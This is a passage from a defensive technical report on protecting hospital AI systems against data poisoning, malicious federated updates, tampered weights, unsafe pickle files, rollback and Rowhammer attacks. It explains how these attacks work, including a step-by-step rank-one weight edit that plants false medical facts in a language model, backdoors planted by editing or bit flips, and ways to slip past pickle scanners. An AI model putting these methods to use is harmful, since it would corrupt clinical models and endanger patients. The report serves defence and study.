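Suppose five hospitals propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0, and the last hospital is malicious. The mean is 13.0 / 5 = 2.6, more than twice what any honest hospital proposed. The median is 1.0. With β = 0.2, the coordinator drops one value from each end, and the trimmed mean is (1.0 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 1.03. If the attacker had sent 9,000, the mean would have been about 1,800, but the median and trimmed mean would not have changed.

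Now suppose the attacker sends 0.9. The trimmed mean becomes (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.97, while the honest hospitals' average is 1.0. The coordinator cannot reject 0.9 as an outlier, because an honest hospital sent the same number. The error is small, but the attacker can push in the same direction for hundreds of rounds and on every weight.

Suppose instead that every hospital is honest, and the fifth sends an update of 3.0 because it treats children. The trimmed mean is again 1.03, and the coordinator has discarded what the model could have learned about children. Yin and colleagues' guarantees depend on every participant's data coming from the same distribution, as if patients were assigned to hospitals at random, but in practice hospitals treat very different groups of patients.

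#### Tests on real hospital data

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight ways to combine participants' updates. Most earlier tests had used 20 to 100 artificial participants, but Malkani used data already divided by hospital or region: heart disease data from four hospitals, breast cancer data from six regions and skin lesion data from six centres.

Some robust methods can't be used with only a few participants. Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least 2f + 3 participants to withstand f attackers, so four hospitals can't use it against even one. With four hospitals and one attacker, the trimmed mean averages only the middle two values, which makes it identical to the median. If two of the four hospitals are attackers, none of the robust methods is valid.

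Weighting hospitals by their number of patients improved plain averaging when every hospital was honest. But one skin centre held 53.4% of the training images, so the weighted median was equal to that centre's update and the other five centres had essentially no influence.

When a large hospital turns malicious, the group suffers the attack and loses that hospital's honest data. To measure the effect of losing the data alone, Malkani also retrained each model without that hospital. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the largest participant attacked. For skin lesions, accuracy is averaged over the lesion types.

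| Method | Heart: lost data / attack | Skin: lost data / attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −8.2 / −7.2 | −10.6 / −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 / +0.3 | −7.5 / −3.8 |
| Median weighted by patients | −4.5 / −4.3 | −11.4 / −25.1 |

On the heart data, the median blocked the attack completely, but the total loss was larger than with the mean (18.8 points against 15.4). On the skin data, the median was clearly better than the mean under attack but less accurate when everyone was honest (44.3% against 49.6%).

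In the most worrying result, the malicious hospital kept its update within one standard deviation of the honest hospitals' average. On the heart data, this subtle attack barely affected the worst-served honest hospital under the plain mean, but that hospital lost 9.5 points under the median defence, probably because one well-placed value can shift the median of a small group.

Malkani recommends centred clipping, an unweighted method that limits how much any single update can change the result. Without an attack, it barely reduced accuracy. He also advises monitoring each hospital's results separately, since the pooled average hid much of the damage. His models were small and simple, and the attacks aimed to lower accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about backdoors, which don't lower accuracy. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026)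 cites earlier work in which a single malicious participant planted a backdoor that survived ordinary averaging.

Abtahi considers robust aggregation inadequate against sophisticated attackers but still names it the primary defence for federated learning. Both positions are defensible because the coordinator has few other options.

### Checking the model's statements

If poisoned data gets past these defences, the hospital can still check what a language model writes. Alber and colleagues, who trained models on false medical articles, built a checker around a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The checker flags text containing medical relationships that don't match those in the graph.

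The checker caught 91.9% of harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that about one in five of its flags was a false alarm. That proportion would probably be higher on a ward, where harmful text is rarer than in an experiment with poisoned models. If 10 of 1,000 summaries contained a harmful claim and the checker wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would catch about nine of the ten and raise 99 false alarms.

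This kind of checker tests statements against general medical knowledge, so it can miss many dangerous errors in a patient summary. If Calder Point's summariser leaves out a penicillin allergy, there is no false statement to flag. If it writes that a patient takes metformin when she doesn't, the relationship between metformin and diabetes is still correct. New treatments may be missing from the graph, so the checker could flag true statements about them. The checker also does not repair the poisoned model, and it cannot check an X-ray classifier's probabilities.

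An attacker could also poison the knowledge graph. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues studied graphs that software builds from published papers. They used a language model to write fake abstracts, each promoting a drug for a disease it does not treat. For 71.3% of the drug and disease pairs they tested, adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million papers used to build the graph moved the pair from the top 1,000 to the top 10 in relevance. A hospital that relies on a knowledge graph therefore also needs to check the graph's sources.

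For images, Abtahi suggests using models whose intermediate results a person can verify. One example is Dynasmile, orthodontic software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements. A poisoned version would be easy to catch if it put a landmark in an anatomically impossible place, but hard to catch if it moved the landmark by only two millimetres, to a plausible position.

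### Disagreement between models

A hospital could also run several models on the same patient and investigate when they disagree. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2025) proposed this for a different purpose in *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI*. They wanted clinicians to see diagnoses that a majority vote would hide, such as a rare regional disease that only one model identifies. In a demonstration, they gave invented cases to more than 30 language models and sorted the diagnoses by how many models produced them.

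Abtahi's later article adapts MEDLEY to detect poisoning. The hospital first measures how often its models disagree in normal use, since even expert radiologists disagree on roughly 3% to 5% of cases. It then watches for changes in that pattern, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one demographic group. If one vendor's model departs from several others that still agree, the hospital mainly suspects that vendor's training data. If all the models agree but differ from their older versions, medical practice has probably changed.

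Suppose two classifiers at Calder Point normally disagree on 4% of 10,000 X-rays a month, or 400. Poisoned training data in one of them causes 20 more disagreements, all among a group of 200 patients. The overall rate rises only to 4.2%, but the rate in that group rises from 4% to 14%.

Nobody has shown that using disagreement between models to detect poisoned training data works in a hospital. Abtahi labels the proposed configurations "unvalidated" and lists the computing cost, the number of alerts and the false-alarm rate as open questions. In the 2025 demonstration, agreement between the models ranged from 95% on some cases to 48% on a case of dementia with Lewy bodies. Where models already disagree that much, extra disagreement caused by poisoned data would be hard to detect.

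The method also depends on the models having different weaknesses. Abtahi thinks this is likely when their designs and training data differ. But many language models are trained on the same public web text, and products from two vendors may share a base model. If both contain the same poison, they will give the same wrong answer. Like version comparison, the method also misses a dormant backdoor.

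### Privacy rules and auditing

Several of these checks work better with more patients' records in one place, which privacy law discourages. Abtahi argues that HIPAA and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, therefore create blind spots that attackers can use. The clearest example is the scenario in which hundreds of fake patients recite scripted histories to AI scribes. Each visit looks normal by itself, so the hospital would have to compare visits across patients to detect the script. If the fake patients visited several institutions, the comparison would have to include records from more than one of them.

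According to the same article, however, both laws allow some processing for healthcare operations or legitimate security interests, and the difficulties are operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. Hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records partly because they worry about compliance. Abtahi presents this interpretation of the law as the research team's own, not as legal advice. Like the article's other detection times, the delay it attributes to privacy rules is an expert judgement.

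Many checks do not need patients' identities. Spectral screening uses images and labels, and a vendor can compare model versions on de-identified cases. For checks that need identifiable records, a hospital can write a formal monitoring protocol that sets out the purpose, the legal basis and who may see the results. Hospitals looking for the same pattern can each search their own records and share only the counts.

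Defending training data is harder in federated learning because individual updates can leak information about patients. The NSA guide recommends secure multi-party computation, a family of techniques that can combine the hospitals' updates without revealing any one of them. But a coordinator that receives only the total cannot take a median or discard an outlier. To do either, the hospitals would need a more elaborate protocol that performs the calculation on hidden values.

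*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* proposes that hospitals and banks combine robust aggregation with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. The noise can reduce accuracy, and a subtle malicious update may be harder to distinguish from it.

Monitoring each hospital separately, as Malkani advises, avoids most of this conflict. Each hospital tests the shared model on its own patients and reports only the model's accuracy, broken down by subgroup where subgroups are large enough to protect individual patients' privacy. A malicious hospital can misreport its own result but cannot change the others' results.

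## Hashing, signing and safely loading model files

An attacker who can write to a model's weight file does not need to poison its training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in open language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters by editing about 1.1% of the weights. In a model the size of Calder Point's summariser, that would be about 77 million weights, all in one layer.

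The technique treats part of a layer as a lookup table. When the model reads "insulin", the layer computes a list of numbers k, called a key, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The result, v = Wk, carries facts about insulin, such as its use in treating high blood sugar. An attacker takes three steps to make the model write that insulin treats low blood sugar instead.

1. Run a sentence about insulin through the model and record the key k.
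2. Search for a value v′ that makes the model finish the sentence with the false answer.
3. Replace W with W + (v′ − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k and the matrix C describes how the model's keys vary.

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v′, so the model now retrieves the false fact. For any other key q, the output changes by (v′ − Wk) × (uᵀq / uᵀk), which is close to zero if q has little in common with k. The model's answers about asthma, for example, should barely change.

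Han and colleagues tested the attack on 1,025 medical facts. It made the false completions far more probable, even when they reworded the prompt, and the models also used the planted facts when writing free text. After one edit, the model GPT-J repeatedly described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general language test would not have detected the edits. The researchers also wrote a false statement for every question in a set from the US medical licensing exam, but an edited Llama 3 gave a different answer from the original model only 36.0% of the time.

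Later studies confirm that the attack works, but their evidence on how hard it is to detect is mixed. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a well-known version of the technique, Rank-One Model Editing, on Llama 3. The edited model gave the planted answer 99.1% of the time, up from 22.0% before the edit. The paper describes the model's general abilities as largely preserved, but the edit scored only 41.7% on locality, which measures whether answers outside the edit stay the same. A hospital that asked enough unrelated questions might notice something wrong.

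Attackers can also use weight editing to plant backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes an editing method called BadEdit, whose attacks often succeeded nearly 100% of the time with negligible loss of normal performance. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review written for health systems, warns that an attacker could edit an open model and share it on Hugging Face, the largest public site for models. Calder Point's fine-tuning would not necessarily remove the edit, since Han and colleagues expect planted facts to carry over into fine-tuned versions.

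Someone who has only the edited model can sometimes find and undo the change. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 600 edited weight matrices to predict the planted answer from the weights alone. Accuracy ranged from 88.5% to 99.7%, depending on the model and the editing method. An edit leaves an unusually strong pattern in the weight matrix it changes, so they also tried deleting the strongest patterns (the components with the largest singular values). At best, this restored the original answer in 94.5% of cases for GPT-2 XL, but in only 62.9% for the newer Qwen2.5.

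A hospital that can get a trustworthy hash of the original model can compare it with the hash of its own copy, a simpler option that Han and colleagues also suggest.

### Signing a whole model

An intruder can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768 by changing one byte of the summariser's 14 GB weight file. In a common 16-bit format, 0.5 is stored as the bytes 38 00 and 32,768 as 78 00. The file's name and size stay the same, but about half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash change.

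A model includes other files besides its weights, such as a tokenizer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if a publisher signs each file separately, users can combine files that never belonged together. An attacker could pair the summariser's current weights with a tokenizer from an earlier version. Both signatures would be valid, but the model would process its input incorrectly.

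The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids this by putting one signature on a list of all the files. OpenSSF is a foundation for open-source software security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The publisher's software signs a model as follows.

1. Hash every file, or every chunk of the large ones.
2. Write a manifest that lists each file's path and hash.
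3. Put the manifest in a standard ("canonical") form with a fixed order and layout. Otherwise two programs could describe the same files in different ways and get different results. The software can also compute a root hash here, a single value that identifies the whole model.
4. Sign the manifest with the private key.
5. Save the manifest, the signature and the public key or certificate in a separate file next to the model.

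Calder Point then runs the checks in this order.

1. Compare the signer's identity with the hospital's list of accepted signers.
2. Check the signature on the manifest.
3. Recompute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest.
4. Stop if any hash differs, or if a file is missing or does not appear in the manifest.
5. Load the model from the copy that passed.

The identity check matters because a valid signature can come from anyone. An attacker could alter the model, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key. The signature would be mathematically valid, and the hospital could tell that it came from an unknown signer only by checking its list.

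*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model immediately after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. If Calder Point checked the summariser only on arrival, an intruder could swap the file a month later without being caught by that check. In Red Hat's demonstration, the user signs a 2-billion-parameter IBM model and then deletes its configuration file, and verification fails even though the weights are intact.

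Repeated checks have to be quick, so large files are hashed in chunks. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so hashing a file whole uses only one processor core. If a core can hash 1 GB per second, the 14 GB file takes 14 seconds. Split into 14 chunks of 1 GB, the default size according to Sigstore's *Releases*, it could take about one second on 14 cores, if the disk can supply the data that fast. Chunk hashes also show which part of a file changed, since 13 of the 14 still match after the one-byte change.

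### Long-lived keys and short-lived certificates

Publishers have traditionally kept one signing key for years. This is simple and works without an internet connection, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models until customers stop accepting that key. Publishers can lower the risk by keeping the signing key in the same secure storage that protects encryption keys.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to keep a signing key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software first proves its identity, or the developer's, through an ordinary login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links a new key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log. Customers can check the signature years later because the log entry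 shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

A thief who copies the key an hour later gains nothing, but one who takes over the developer's login account can still request a certificate and sign a malicious model. The log will record this, which helps only if someone at the company reads the log and notices a signature nobody there made.

Sigstore recommends its own service as the default, which is reasonable for a public model. OMS also accepts ordinary keys, certificates from an organisation's own authority and private copies of Sigstore. No outsider needs to verify Calder Point's summariser, so the hospital's existing certificate authority would probably be enough. The hospital would then not have to publish a record of every model it signs.

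### What publishers sign, and who does it

A hash in a manifest supports only the claim that these are the files the signer had. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, and a publisher can sign all of them as attestations.

- An integrity claim states that model X has a particular hash.
- A provenance claim states that a particular process made model X from particular inputs. Calder Point's team might attest that it fine-tuned a base model with a given root hash on the March version of its clinical notes.
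- A property claim states that model X has some other property, such as 90% sensitivity for pneumonia on a named set of X-rays.

A signed claim can still be false. CoSAI says customers can stop trusting a publisher whose claims turn out to be false, but that does little to help a hospital that has already used the model on patients.

CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At level 1, a publisher treats the model as a sealed package and signs its files. At level 2, the model's signature also links to the signatures of the models and other components used to build it, so a customer can trace where it came from. At level 3, the attestations contain structured details that software can check against a policy. For example, a server at Calder Point could reject any classifier without a signed test result from the past year. Hospitals will have suppliers at different levels, and CoSAI advises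 falling back on whatever partial checks a supplier's signatures allow.

Some organisations now sign their models, but adoption is uneven. The project released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The chipmaker NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, a practice that CoSAI dates to March 2025 and Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates to July. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the format, reported that Google was working on a prototype.

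NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. CoSAI would like an additional signature at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model between then and publication.

*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, finds that model repositories still lack strong provenance, signing and automated backdoor checks. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* notes that no production framework for federated learning requires hospitals to verify a signature on the shared model. In one of that study's attacks, the model sent to hospitals contains an extra module that exposes their training reports. The module adds about 193,000 parameters to a model with 13.4 million, so even counting the parameters would reveal it.

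### Files that run code when a hospital loads them

Loading a malicious model file can compromise a server before the model makes any predictions. Google (2025) lists this as a machine-learning supply-chain risk, along with altered weights and backdoors built into a model's architecture.

The best-known unsafe format is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Many weight files for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, use it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and some of those instructions call Python functions. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command, for instance to send patient notes to an outside address. Python runs the command while loading the file, and the weights then load normally, so the user sees a working model.

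Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, has no such instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each block of weights by name, number type, shape and position, followed by plain numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without needing to call any function named in the file. This protects the server, but an attacker can still tamper with the numbers themselves, and Han and colleagues' edited weights could be stored in a safetensors file. Some models also come with separate Python files, which a loading tool may run if the user allows it.

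A hospital with an old pickle file can convert it to safetensors. Converting it normally requires loading the pickle file once, so staff should do this on an isolated machine without patient data.

Pickle scanners are useful but can miss malicious files. Many search for functions on a blocklist, such as those that run system commands. Python and its libraries contain thousands of functions, and an attacker needs only one harmful function that the list omits. The attacker can also put the harmful instruction first and corrupt the rest of the file. A scanner may fail on the corrupted file and report nothing, but Python executes instructions in order, so it runs the harmful one before reaching the corrupted part. An allowlist is safer because the loader rejects everything except the few functions required to rebuild the weights. PyTorch provides this through its "weights_only" setting.

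#### The MONAI advisories

Software has to use the safe setting everywhere, which is harder than it sounds. In September 2025, public advisories described three flaws in MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging models, of the kind that Calder Point's vendor might use. Each flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

- One function automatically unpickled any data entry whose name had a certain ending, without any safety check, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025). INCIBE is Spain's cybersecurity institute.
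- INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) reports that MONAI used the weights-only setting in one place but not in others, such as the code that loads checkpoints (saved models that developers use as a starting point for training).
- MONAI unpacked zip files without checking where their contents would go, so a malicious archive could overwrite system files, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-58755* (2025) explains.

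An attacker still has to persuade someone to load the file. That may not be difficult, since INCIBE says it is common to download pretrained models to save time and money. The consequences could be serious in a hospital, because imaging software often has access to patient data and internal networks, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-58756*.

MONAI's unpickling flaws took longer to fix than the vulnerability records suggested. INCIBE's entry for the unpickling function lists no fixed version, while Kodem's *CVE-2025-58757* gives 1.5.1 as the fix. Upgrading to 1.5.1 still left developers exposed to a similar flaw elsewhere in MONAI. SecureLayer7's *MONAI algo_from_pickle() Unsafe Pickle Deserialization RCE (Incomplete Fix)* found that an earlier advisory had credited the wrong code change with fixing that flaw. The change dealt with zip files, and nobody edited the vulnerable file between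 July 2024 and the release of version 1.5.2 in January 2026. Version 1.6.0 disables the affected functions by default.

Until version 1.6.0, MONAI's reader for NumPy files (arrays of numbers) also accepted pickled data, according to SecureLayer7's *MONAI NumpyReader Unsafe Deserialization via allow_pickle=True*. Pickled data can run code when loaded, so an attacker could target a vendor through a partner hospital's images as well as through a downloaded model.

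Signature checks would stop a file from an unknown source only if they ran before any program unpacked or loaded it. If Calder Point unzipped a model before verifying it, a malicious archive could overwrite the software that does the verifying.

### The AI bill of materials

When such a flaw becomes public, Calder Point has to find out which of its systems contain MONAI, and which version. A software bill of materials lists a product's components for this purpose. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post by ralphbean on the signing project's discussion page, defines the AI version as also covering training datasets and base models.

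Shortened bills for the hospital's two systems might contain these entries.

| Component | X-ray classifier | Summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | None; the vendor trained its own network | Public model with 7 billion parameters, with its root hash |
| Training data | Pooled X-rays, March release, with the dataset's hash | Base model: undisclosed. Fine-tuning: 20,000 clinical notes, with the dataset's hash |
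| Main software | MONAI 1.5.0, PyTorch | PyTorch, tokenizer library |

The hospital can find the classifier immediately by searching for "MONAI", then ask the vendor whether the product uses the vulnerable functions. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the same kind of search finds every model trained on it.

A manifest covers the files the hospital receives, while a bill of materials also covers what went into making them. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by ralphbean, describes attaching each attestation to the model's root hash. If the vendor signs its bill of materials this way, nobody can pass off the bill for version 3 as the bill for version 4.

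The bill of materials can include only what the supplier knows. Calder Point can write "undisclosed" next to the base model's training data, but that does not help it find poisoned examples there. The hospital also depends on accurate advisories. The MONAI advisory that credited the wrong fix would have falsely reassured even a vendor with a perfect inventory.

### When the signature is valid and the model is bad

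CoSAI acknowledges that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A classifier trained on poisoned X-rays can still have a valid signature.

A malicious model also passes every check if an attacker signs it with the vendor's stolen key. The vendor can revoke the key once it discovers the theft, but hospitals then have to stop trusting genuine models signed with it too, unless a reliable timestamp shows that the vendor signed them before the theft. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers inserted their code during the build, and the company then signed the product itself. CoSAI wrongly cites this attack as an example of a leaked key. Short-lived certificates would not have prevented it. Separate attestations from the build and publishing systems might have made it harder, since the attackers would have had to compromise or deceive both.

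#### Reinstalling an old version

In a rollback attack, the attacker replaces a model with an older version that has a genuine signature. Suppose the vendor discovers a backdoor in version 3 of the classifier and releases a clean version 4. An intruder on the update server puts version 3 back, along with its original signature file. The signer is on Calder Point's list, the signature is valid and every hash matches, so the hospital installs the backdoored version. Short-lived certificates do not prevent this, because Sigstore signatures are designed to remain verifiable after the certificate expires.

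To stop this, the hospital needs to know which versions are acceptable now. One method is to put a version number in the signed manifest and have the server reject any version lower than the last one it installed. The server has to store that number where the intruder cannot reset it. Red Hat describes a format that can include the model's version, but Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues list custom fields as a future addition to OMS, so a hospital should not assume the number is there. Calder Point could instead keep its own signed list of approved root hashes and remove version 3 from it as soon as the vendor reports the backdoor.

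Sometimes, though, a hospital needs to go back to an earlier validated version, for instance because version 4 performs badly. Calder Point could allow a return to version 2 if two people approve. They would check that version 2 has no known backdoor and put its hash back on the list.

#### Fine-tuning and other legitimate changes

A signature check also fails when the hospital deliberately changes the model. When Calder Point fine-tunes its base model on clinical notes, the weights change and the publisher's signature no longer matches. Converting the weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory has the same effect, even without further training.

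The hospital therefore has to verify the base model before fine-tuning and sign the new files with its own identity afterwards. It includes a provenance claim with the root hash of the base model, the hash of the notes and the version of the training code, so that an investigator can trace the summariser back to the publisher's original. If the hospital skips the first check, it may sign a model that someone altered before fine-tuning began.

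Some teams fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, and leaving the base weights unchanged. The publisher's signature on those weights stays valid, which can be misleading because the adapter changes the model's behaviour and is not covered by the signature. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes research in which one backdoored adapter infects many applications as people share it and combine it with other adapters. Calder Point's manifest should list the base model and the adapter together.

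### Changing weights in memory after the check

Verification covers the file on disk, but an attacker may be able to use a method called Rowhammer to change the weights after the server has loaded them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). A program reads certain rows of memory so quickly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The program does not need permission to write to the neighbouring rows.

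In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They hammered four banks of its memory and found eight bits that would flip. The attacking program reserved the memory around one of these bits, then released it at the right moment so the victim model's weights landed there.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In a 16-bit weight, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One flip of this kind cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The other four classifiers in the test also fell below 0.5%. These were the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by more than 99% on average. Flips in the less significant bits had almost no effect.

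The attack required the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim, with the GPU's error correction off. It caused no flips in tests on two other NVIDIA models, the A100 and the RTX 3080. Calder Point runs the summariser on its own server, so an intruder would first have to get a program onto it. A hospital that rents time on a shared cloud GPU has more reason to worry.

A backdoor could go unnoticed for longer than a classifier that is right only 0.08% of the time. *BridgeHammer* (2026) cites earlier work, OneFlip, in which flipping a single bit was enough to install a backdoor in some models. It is uncertain how well this would work outside a laboratory. *ROBBIN* (2026) criticises previous attacks for ignoring the other bit flips that happen at the same time on a real device, which can spoil the backdoor or ruin the model's accuracy.

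Error correction adds check bits to the data in memory. On these GPUs, it can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence, and *GPUHammer* reports that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%. That was good advice in 2025, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved attack that defeats error correction. With error correction off, the attack caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block, which is more than error correction can repair.

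With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each one disabled the GPU until someone reset it, and recovery in the cloud can take up to 20 minutes. The researchers also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator privileges on the machine, which would let them change the weights directly or switch off signature checking, without targeting particular bits.

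Error correction is still worth having because it stops the weaker attacks, but a hospital should also avoid sharing a GPU with other customers. *GPUHammer* notes that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns each GPU to one customer, which prevents this kind of tampering between customers.

Calder Point can also check the weights while the model is running. Software often rearranges weights as it loads them, so the hash of the memory may not match the hash of the file. The server can hash the memory immediately after loading a verified file and compare later hashes with that one. Running a few known X-rays through the classifier takes less computation and would reveal a large drop in accuracy, but it would miss a backdoor. If either check runs hourly, the classifier could use altered weights for up to an hour before anyone knew.

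## Encrypting model weights and controlling who can copy them

Copying a weight file does not change it, so hashes and signatures do not reveal theft. An intruder on Calder Point's network could send out the summariser's 14 GB weight file in about two minutes over a one-gigabit connection.

A rival manufacturer could use a stolen X-ray classifier without collecting or labelling any images. An attacker could practise evading the classifier on a private copy, leaving no failed attempts in the hospital's logs. The weights may also hold traces of patient records.

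The base model under Calder Point's summariser does not need to be kept secret, because anyone can download it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that a hospital can run an open model locally without sharing data with the developer. But Calder Point should keep the fine-tuned version secret, because it was trained on the hospital's own clinical notes. If the team fine-tuned with an adapter, that small file contains everything the notes added to the model. It needs the same protection as the full fine-tuned weights, and at perhaps 100 MB it is much easier to copy out unnoticed.

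### Encrypting the file and guarding the key

Disk encryption protects the weights while the server is off, because a thief who steals the disk gets only scrambled data. Once the server starts, the operating system unlocks the disk and decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. An administrator can then copy the weights with an ordinary copy command, and so can an intruder who takes over the administrator's account.

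Envelope encryption keeps the stored file encrypted even while the server is running. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts on request without releasing the master key. Calder Point's software stores the summariser in four steps.

1. Generate a random 256-bit data key.
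2. Encrypt the weights with the data key, using AES-256 in a mode called GCM, which also detects later changes to the encrypted file.
3. Send the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the master key and returns the result, called the wrapped key.
4. Store the wrapped key next to the encrypted weights and erase the original data key from memory.

When the summariser starts, the server has to get the data key back.

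1. The server sends the wrapped key and proof of its own identity to the key service, the software that controls access to the HSM.
2. The key service checks that this server may load this model, and logs the request.
3. The HSM decrypts the data key, and the key service sends it to the server over an encrypted connection.
4. The server decrypts the weights into memory and erases the data key.

Decrypting the weights adds little delay. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a top speed of about 13.9 GB per second for AES-256-GCM on one core of a recent Intel processor. At that speed, decrypting the summariser takes about a second.

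A storage administrator can still copy the encrypted file, or find it in an old backup, but cannot read it without the data key. Replacing the master key also takes little work, because the hospital only has to re-encrypt a 32-byte data key for each model. The main new risk is to availability. If Calder Point has only one HSM and it fails, the summariser cannot restart. If there is also no backup of the master key, the hospital can never decrypt the stored weights.

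The same method protects updates. TLS encrypts the connection between the vendor and the hospital, but the vendor's update server would still hold readable weights. If the vendor encrypts the file before uploading it and sends the data key separately to the hospital's key service, an intruder on the update server can copy the file but cannot decrypt it.

#### Who may copy the weights

RAND, a US research organisation, recommends restricting access to weights by role, keeping a central inventory of models in use, and storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some AI companies' weights are still on researchers' laptops.

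At Calder Point, only the model server's account should be able to request the data key. Engineers can test the summariser by sending it records, so they do not need a copy of the weights to do this. Exporting the weights should require a second person's approval.

A cap on outgoing traffic also slows the theft of weights. If the summariser writes 1,000 summaries a day at 2 KB each, its server needs to send out only about 2 MB a day. With a cap of 20 MB a day, an intruder would need almost two years to send out 14 GB of weights, but only five days to send out a 100 MB adapter.

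### Protecting weights while the model runs

Envelope encryption stops protecting the weights once the server has decrypted them. Asad and Grunseid explain that during normal operation the weights and the patients' text are unencrypted in memory, where the host's operating system or someone with physical access can read them. An administrator could also copy the server's credentials and use them to request the data key.

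A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses both problems. The processor encrypts one virtual machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server, including its operating system, never receives. Intel's version is called TDX. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU and its connection to the processor.

The key service also needs evidence that it is dealing with a genuine TEE running the right software. It gets this through remote attestation.

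1. The processor hashes the software as it loads into the protected virtual machine.
2. The key service sends the machine a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and the random number. Its signing key has a certificate that leads back to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
4. The key service checks both signatures and compares the hashes with its list of approved software.
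5. If everything matches, the key service sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can decrypt.

If an administrator adds a program to copy the weights, the hash changes and the key service withholds the key. But attestation identifies the software and does not check it for flaws. If the approved summariser has a bug that lets an intruder run commands inside the TEE, the intruder can read the weights there.

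| Attacker | Disk encryption | Envelope encryption | Envelope encryption with a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a disk from a switched-off server | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Storage administrator who copies the file | Exposed | Protected | Protected |
| Administrator of the running server | Exposed | Exposed | Protected, unless the hardware has a flaw |
| Intruder inside the model software | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

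A TEE is most useful when someone else, such as a cloud company, runs the server. The vendor could also use one to keep its classifier secret from Calder Point, by releasing the data key only to a TEE running the vendor's software. The hospital would then depend on the vendor's key service whenever it restarted the server, so the contract should cover what happens if that service goes down or the vendor goes bankrupt.

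#### The cost in speed

Measured slowdowns vary widely. The table shows how much throughput, the amount of work completed per second, fell when researchers switched on confidential computing.

| Study | NVIDIA GPU | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Running language models | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | H100 | Running a 7-billion-parameter model | 15.0% |
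| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Running a 30-billion-parameter model | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running language models, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Running language models, poorly suited software or workload | 30–40% |
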